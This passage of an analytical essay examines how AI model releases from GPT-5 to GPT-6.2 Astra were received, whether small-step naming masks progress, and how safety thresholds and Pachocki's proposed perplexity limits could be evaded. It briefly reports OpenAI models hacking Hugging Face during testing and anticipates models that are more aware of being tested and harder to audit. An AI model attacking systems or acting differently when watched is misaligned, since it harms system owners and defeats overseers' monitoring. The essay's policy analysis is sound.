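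Marcus also had a personal reason to like the model. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra wrote compact notes on the objects and rules it had discovered and used them to plan its moves. Marcus has campaigned for AI with such "symbolic world models" for nearly a decade, and he called the result "*extraordinarily* vindicating". His change of tone may reflect how Astra worked more than how far it had advanced. He described his verdict as very tentative.

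Users could also see more of what Astra did. OpenAI promoted it as a model that fills in forms, updates records and troubleshoots software, and by then many businesses had already delegated work to AI. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code had frequent outages in the spring because demand was so strong, according to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*. Someone who delegates a task can tell whether the model finished it and how long it took. In OpenAI's simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per computer task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

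The mathematical results were also easier to grasp. Lovely had called the earlier advances "largely illegible" to outsiders, but this time OpenAI said that its model had helped solve long-standing open problems. A reader needs no mathematics to understand that an AI system helped solve a problem that experts had failed to solve. The news is also binary, like whether the lake froze in the climate experiments.

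Security incidents had changed the mood by September. In July, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face during testing, and in August the company paused some internal work on Astra to add safeguards. It then announced that Astra could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. Such warnings also made the model sound powerful, as they had after GPT-4.

Finally, OpenAI chose which model to call GPT-6 after seeing how people reacted to GPT-5, and it had apparently passed over Spud for the name. If it waited for a model it expected to impress people, the warm reception partly reflects that choice and is weaker evidence of how people respond to whole-number version names in general.

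These differences are consistent with the other two views but lend little support to either. GPT-6's reception fits the view that the slowdown was real, since the model came after pretraining had improved. But GPT-5.5 also came after that improvement, and the ECI shows no unusual jump at Astra. The name view can explain almost any result, because nobody measured what people expected. On that view, people should have been disappointed if they took Brockman's promises seriously, but pleasantly surprised if GPT-5 had taught them to ignore such promises. A survey of expectations just before each launch could have distinguished these possibilities.

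Two whole-number releases from one company can refute a rule that allows no exceptions, but they are weak evidence about a tendency. Suppose GPT-6 had a 30% chance of a warm reception if the small-steps view is right, since a good launch can make up for a small step, and a 60% chance if a rival view is right. The warm reception would then double the odds against the small-steps view, but someone who had given it a 50% chance would still give it one in three. The reception would be even weaker evidence if OpenAI's choice of model made a warm one likely whichever view is right.

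### GPT-6.2, a stronger model that people liked less

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 11 weeks after the first Astra, under a name that suggested only a small improvement. It scored 62 on Artificial Analysis's index, up from 57, and matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. With memory kept between moves, it became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Under the standard rules it scored 70.3%, up from the first Astra's 62.7%.

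Most of the user reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra that Mowshowitz collected in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* were negative. The harshest came from Every, a 30-person company that tries new models on its own work before their release. No one there who tried the model switched to it. They found its writing clearly worse and said that it stopped too early when building software. People with very hard technical problems were much happier, including a user who said it had finished a mathematics project they had worked on for two months with Claude Opus 5.5.

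Mowshowitz himself complained that the model could solve extremely hard problems but often failed to work out what the user wanted. Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". Like the petition for GPT-4o, the criticism was about how the model behaved, which isn't described by its version number or its score on an index.

When GPT-6.2 got bad reviews, Mowshowitz worried that a capable model with poor judgement had arrived just as AI was starting to automate AI research. He did not suspect a plateau. Newsroom America likewise reports that METR's November study of Anthropic had sparked fears of runaway self-improvement. GPT-5, by contrast, came out less than a year after the press had first reported a "wall" in AI progress, so disappointment with it fitted an existing story. Whether people extend their complaints about one model to AI in general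 may depend as much on the prevailing story as on the release itself.

The perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 drew little excitement. Mowshowitz introduced it by remarking that the test "continues to exist, I suppose". Eleven weeks earlier, a score of 99.9% on the same test had been one of the main arguments for calling Astra a breakthrough.

### How quickly developers move on

Developers replace their models quickly, according to a November 2026 report by Vercel, summarized in Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel*. Vercel's AI Gateway connects developers' applications to models from many providers and handles more than 100 trillion tokens a month. More than half of requests to language models went to models less than two months old, up from fewer than three in ten. Within a month of a model's peak, three in four teams that had used it had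 moved to another. Of the teams that switched, four in five chose a newer model, and six in ten chose one from a different laboratory.

Vercel puts the "half-life" of a model at about six weeks. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports that a typical model peaks within four weeks of its launch. If three-quarters of its teams leave at a steady rate over the following month, half will have left about two weeks after the peak. The two reports are consistent if Vercel counts the six weeks from launch.

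Switching has probably sped up during 2026. TechRadar's *AI models are becoming outdated at record speed* reports that most tokens in September went to models less than four months old. That figure counts tokens and the November one counts requests, so the two don't show that the typical age of models in use halved in two months. However, TechRadar's November article reports that early adoption has grown since June. By September, models less than two weeks old accounted for almost 17% of use.

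The small-steps view assumes that people's baselines move within weeks or months, whereas the weather study suggested a baseline several years old. Vercel's data show that at least some professional users work with a new model almost every month, so they are unlikely to compare new models with one from the previous year. But the gateway is designed to make switching easy, and its customers are not typical developers, let alone typical ChatGPT users. The data also don't show which model people have in mind when they judge a new one.

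Rapid switching is also a poor measure of excitement, but it does suggest that the new whole number did not put developers off. TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* reports that GPT-6 Astra cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, yet accounted for a third of the gateway's spending on OpenAI models within two days. In its first 12 days it took 7.7% of all spending, more than twice the share of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had launched two days earlier at the same price. Twice as many teams used Astra as Fable.

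But Jev, a cheap, specialised model from TypeSafe AI, had the fastest start in the gateway's history. It makes structured decisions inside other software and doesn't write text. Almost 13% of paying teams used it within 24 hours, compared with less than 7% for other recent models. Claude Opus 5.5, a half-step release, took just over 14% of spending in October, its first full month. Developers seem willing to try any new model that might be useful, whatever its name.

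Teams are less willing to keep paying for the best model. Claude Fable 5's share of spending fell from 13.2% in July to 4.9% in August, as nine out of ten teams that had used it cut back. The largest group moved to Claude Opus 5, which costs about half as much per token. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, processed 56% of tokens in August, up from 13% in April, but accounted for only 14% of spending.

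In October, The Information published an article titled *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. The same month, Mint attributed this loss of interest to cost, reporting that as more employees experimented with AI, businesses found they didn't need the most advanced model for most tasks.

This supports Peter Wildeford's argument that models were already more capable than most users' requests required, and extends it from casual users to developers. A company that sorts invoices with a cheap model gains nothing from a new frontier model, even a much better one. Meanwhile, in November, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the frontier had "changed hands again this week", with Claude Fable 5.2 now ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon. Yet the most widely used paid models on Vercel's gateway in October included Claude Haiku 4.5,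 a small, earlier-generation model that one team in five was still using.

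## Releasing in small steps on purpose, and decisions that rested on a perceived plateau

OpenAI made many intermediate releases partly because of competition, but it has also long described gradual release as a safety policy, which it calls iterative deployment. If small steps make progress harder to see, this policy could leave governments less prepared for powerful AI, which is the opposite of its purpose.

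### Why OpenAI wanted to avoid surprises

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, less than three weeks before GPT-4, explains why the company released models in small steps. By releasing weaker systems first, OpenAI hoped to learn from its mistakes while the stakes were low, and to avoid situations where society has only one chance to get things right. It also wanted people to experience the benefits and harms for themselves, and institutions to have time to adapt the economy and write regulations. It said it would change its plans significantly if the dangers of releasing models, such as misuse or an unsafe race between developers, began to outweigh the benefits.

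Sam Altman defended OpenAI's policy of releasing in small steps on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Sam Altman*). He said OpenAI could have worked in secret until it had GPT-5, but it showed the public every version because "AI and surprise don't go together". Progress felt continuous to him. When Fridman said that outsiders saw leaps, Altman took this as a sign that OpenAI was doing something wrong, and wondered whether it should release GPT-5 "in a different way". Fridman jokingly suggested version names like 4.71 and 4.72 but thought people enjoyed milestones, and Altman admitted that OpenAI did too.

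OpenAI released most of the gain early under other names, then held a milestone launch for GPT-5, which added the small part that remained. GPT-5 met Altman's 2024 standard of not shocking people, since hardly anyone was shocked by what it could do.

### Attention needs some surprise

Altman also credited iterative deployment with making the world pay attention to AI progress and take AGI seriously. Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, implies that getting this attention conflicts with avoiding shocks. ChatGPT and GPT-4 attracted the most attention, and both came as shocks. Soon after GPT-4's release, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly that advanced AI could threaten human existence. By 2025 the models were far more capable, but the press and public dismissed each improvement as a "nothingburger". Lovely concludes that iterative deployment may be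 "intrinsically flawed" as a safety strategy.

The best reply is that society can adapt without being alarmed. A teacher who has spent a year dealing with ChatGPT essays has learned something about AI, even if the latest model didn't impress them. Saving up improvements for one dramatic release would attract more attention, but only once the powerful model was out and there was little time to respond. The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 also shows that frequent releases don't permanently dull people's reactions.

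This reply works better for schools and businesses, which adapt by using the models, than for legislation, which depends on whether politicians think a problem is urgent. Lovely's objection is therefore strongest against the part of OpenAI's plan that relied on governments.

Iterative deployment also can't prepare anyone for models that a company keeps to itself. Lovely expects a developer that automates AI research to have a strong incentive to hide this and use the system to extend its lead. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly sees a reason to withhold exceptional programming models, since rivals could use them in their own work or copy them through distillation. Many safety commitments focus on deployment, so they would not cover the risks of a model used only inside the company.

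### What Washington said and did after GPT-5

On 9 August 2025, two days after GPT-5 came out, the White House's AI adviser David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. He wrote that those narratives had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave all others behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different specialities. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that he also welcomed the competition between five major American companies but warned that the situation could change.

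Sacks wrote that models were showing "strong improvement", not that progress had stopped. His evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that no company had pulled ahead of its rivals. It is weak evidence about the speed of progress, because companies that improve at the same rate will have similar scores whether that rate is fast or slow.

Sriram Krishnan, another White House AI adviser, went further, saying that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*). A commentator called Prinz replied that this "proof" depended on OpenAI's decision to give the name GPT-5 to a cheap, fast model instead of o3 or an unreleased reasoning model that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Altman's own explanation partly supports this. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying OpenAI could have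 built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want it, so it tried to make GPT-5 cheap to run. GPT-5 was therefore a poor guide to the best model OpenAI could build.

The idea that GPT-5 had failed did spread in Washington. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, said that many people who barely used AI had asked him what would happen now. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that OpenAI should have saved the name for a bigger step, and predicted that policymakers would feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI.

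It is much harder to find a decision that GPT-5 changed. Lovely writes that Donald Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China came shortly after Sacks's post. These chips are much weaker than Nvidia's best for training models, but still very good at running them. In April 2025 the US government had imposed a licence requirement that stopped the sales. But in mid-July, about three weeks before GPT-5 came out, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. After the launch, Trump confirmed only the financial terms, saying on 11 August that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. GPT-5's reception can't have caused the July decision, though it may have made it easier to defend.

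A broader claim in the Financial Times has the same problem. The newspaper cited analysts who thought Washington had turned to promoting American chips and models because it no longer saw AGI as a risk. Mowshowitz replies that the administration had made market share its priority months earlier, and had struck a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates before GPT-5 was released. He thinks the disappointing launch gave officials a new talking point for a policy they already had.

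A belief in a plateau also did not stop the same administration from acting later. In September 2026 it signed a voluntary accord with leading AI companies. Altman, in a post quoted by Mowshowitz, says the accord commits the companies to establishing safety standards. The clearest effect of GPT-5's reception in Washington was on what people said. It may also have led them to postpone some actions, but that is difficult to document.

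### Ten small steps through a safety test

A safety rule can have the same weakness as a reviewer who compares each model only with the one before. Suppose a developer measures how often untrained people complete a dangerous laboratory task with a model's help, and withholds any model that raises the success rate by more than 5 percentage points over its predecessor. If the rate is 20% with the first model and each later release adds 3 points, the developer never withholds a release under this rule, even after the total increase exceeds 5 points.

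| Model | Success rate | Gain over previous model | Gain over first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 20% | | |
| 1st later release | 23% | 3 points | 3 points |
| 5th later release | 35% | 3 points | 15 points |
| 6th later release | 38% | 3 points | 18 points |
| 10th later release | 50% | 3 points | 30 points |

All ten releases pass, although the success rate has risen from 20% to 50%. If the developer had released only the last model, it would have failed by a wide margin. Under this rule, a developer can get any total increase approved by dividing it into enough releases. A fixed limit of 35% would stop the sixth release and any other model above that level, however many intermediate models came before it.

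Small steps are as hard for testers to detect as for ordinary users. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 20% to 23%, testers would need about 2,900 attempts with each model, compared with about 39 for a rise from 20% to 50%. A developer that ran a few hundred attempts per release could truthfully report finding no significant increase ten times in a row while the rate rose from 20% to 50% in 3-point steps.

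OpenAI made a comparison of this kind for gpt-oss, which it released two days before GPT-5 as its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Users can easily remove the safety features of open-weight models, so OpenAI tested whether gpt-oss could help someone make a biological weapon. Obsolete reports that OpenAI concluded gpt-oss might slightly extend what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models, but "does not substantially advance the frontier".

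This marginal-risk argument has some merit, because withholding a new model prevents little harm if anyone can already download one that is nearly as good. But once released, gpt-oss becomes part of the baseline for the next model. When several developers argue this way, each can point to the others' latest models, and no single release accounts for the total increase in risk. Lovely worries that such steps will eventually lead to a model that can guide someone through starting a pandemic. It would then be too late to correct the mistake, because nobody can reliably withdraw published weights.

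OpenAI did not rely on this comparison alone. It also trained a version of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, and found that this version performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. That level is a fixed threshold, so a series of small steps would eventually reach it. The case illustrates the marginal argument, but it isn't evidence that the argument let a dangerous model through.

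GPT-4.1 raises a different problem, because OpenAI released it in April 2025 without a system card, the report in which a developer describes a model's risks and safety tests. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

"Frontier" is also a relative term, since it compares a model with the strongest one available. A developer that publishes safety reports only for its frontier models could release a series of weaker models, each better than the last, without reporting on any of them. In practice, the gap in documentation was probably small, since OpenAI published a system card for the stronger o3 the same week. But if the AI Futures Project is right that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1, the company published no separate safety report on the model underlying its flagship.

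### Anthropic's rule for when to test again

Anthropic once had a rule that avoided much of this problem. The October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out how the company would manage severe risks, required a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one to have had a full assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

- The model's performance in risky areas had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) would be expected to bring.
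- Six months' worth of improvements in post-training and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

The baseline was the last fully assessed model, not the last release, so small gains added up. If each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, no single release comes close to a fourfold increase. But the third has about 3.4 times the effective compute of the baseline and the fourth about 5.1 times, so the fourth requires a full assessment whatever it is called.

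Anthropic used a time limit to cover gains that a compute measure might miss, because it had no precise way to measure improvements in post-training. A six-month rule would have required OpenAI to carry out at least four full assessments in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Such triggers only determine when a developer tests again, and the developer still needs a fixed standard for deciding what to do with the results.

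Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026 with a rewritten policy built around roadmaps for future safety measures and published risk reports. Regular reports don't depend on version names either, but they too can miss gradual change if each one covers only what is new since the last.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

In November 2026, alongside OpenAI's pretraining data, Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not pass the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Altman backed the idea. OpenAI had suggested in 2023 that leading developers might one day need to limit the growth of training compute, whereas Pachocki's proposal would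 limit the quality of the base model.

A limit on perplexity would apply to a base model regardless of its name or how many intermediate models its developer had released. Pachocki mainly argues that tests measure abilities people already know about, while better prediction produces new ones that nobody thought to test for. He expects more such abilities at log-perplexities of 0.68 to 0.70, along with models that are harder to audit and more aware of being tested. According to Mint, he also thinks AI could contribute to fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

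A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, points out that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. A developer could therefore keep improving its models while staying under a compute limit. Perplexity has an advantage over such a limit because it would still fall as pretraining improved.

The biggest objection to a limit on log-perplexity is that it wouldn't cover anything done after pretraining. A limit set somewhat below GPT-4's log-perplexity would probably have caught GPT-4.5, which disappointed people, but missed o1, o3 and GPT-5. Ivanov estimates from open-weight models that such a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. At his rates, a gain of 20 ECI points would take about 2.9 years instead of 1.5. He thinks this might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount of slowing. But the slowdown might be smaller in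 practice, because developers would have a strong incentive to shift effort to post-training.

Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average error per token (the log-perplexity). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 190, but one tokenizer divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 300. Their log-perplexities are then 0.76 and 0.63, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model. Three OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that correcting for tokenizers was easy. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would remove this bias, but developers would still have to agree on the test data.

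A limit would also give developers a reason to make their scores look worse. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on text containing a Z because it assigns zero probability to any token with that letter. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, expects that developers could raise perplexity while barely reducing the abilities they care about. Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. Independent testers with secret data would make sabotage harder, but they would need access to base models that companies normally keep private.

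Nobody has decided where the limit should be. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Past data help little in choosing a number, because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. That uncertainty is a reason to set the limit cautiously, but it also makes it hard to persuade a company that it should stop before the next small improvement.

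A smaller first step would be for every leading developer to publish its perplexity scores, as Mowshowitz has urged. This would not limit anything, but it would reveal when a developer had released a large pretraining improvement under a modest name.

Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute, or mandatory delays before deployment. He objects that a limit on finished models would let companies continue their research, so better methods would accumulate while the limit held. Once the limit was lifted, or once someone stole the research and ignored the limit, the next model could be far ahead of the last. OpenAI adopted iterative deployment to avoid that kind of surprise.
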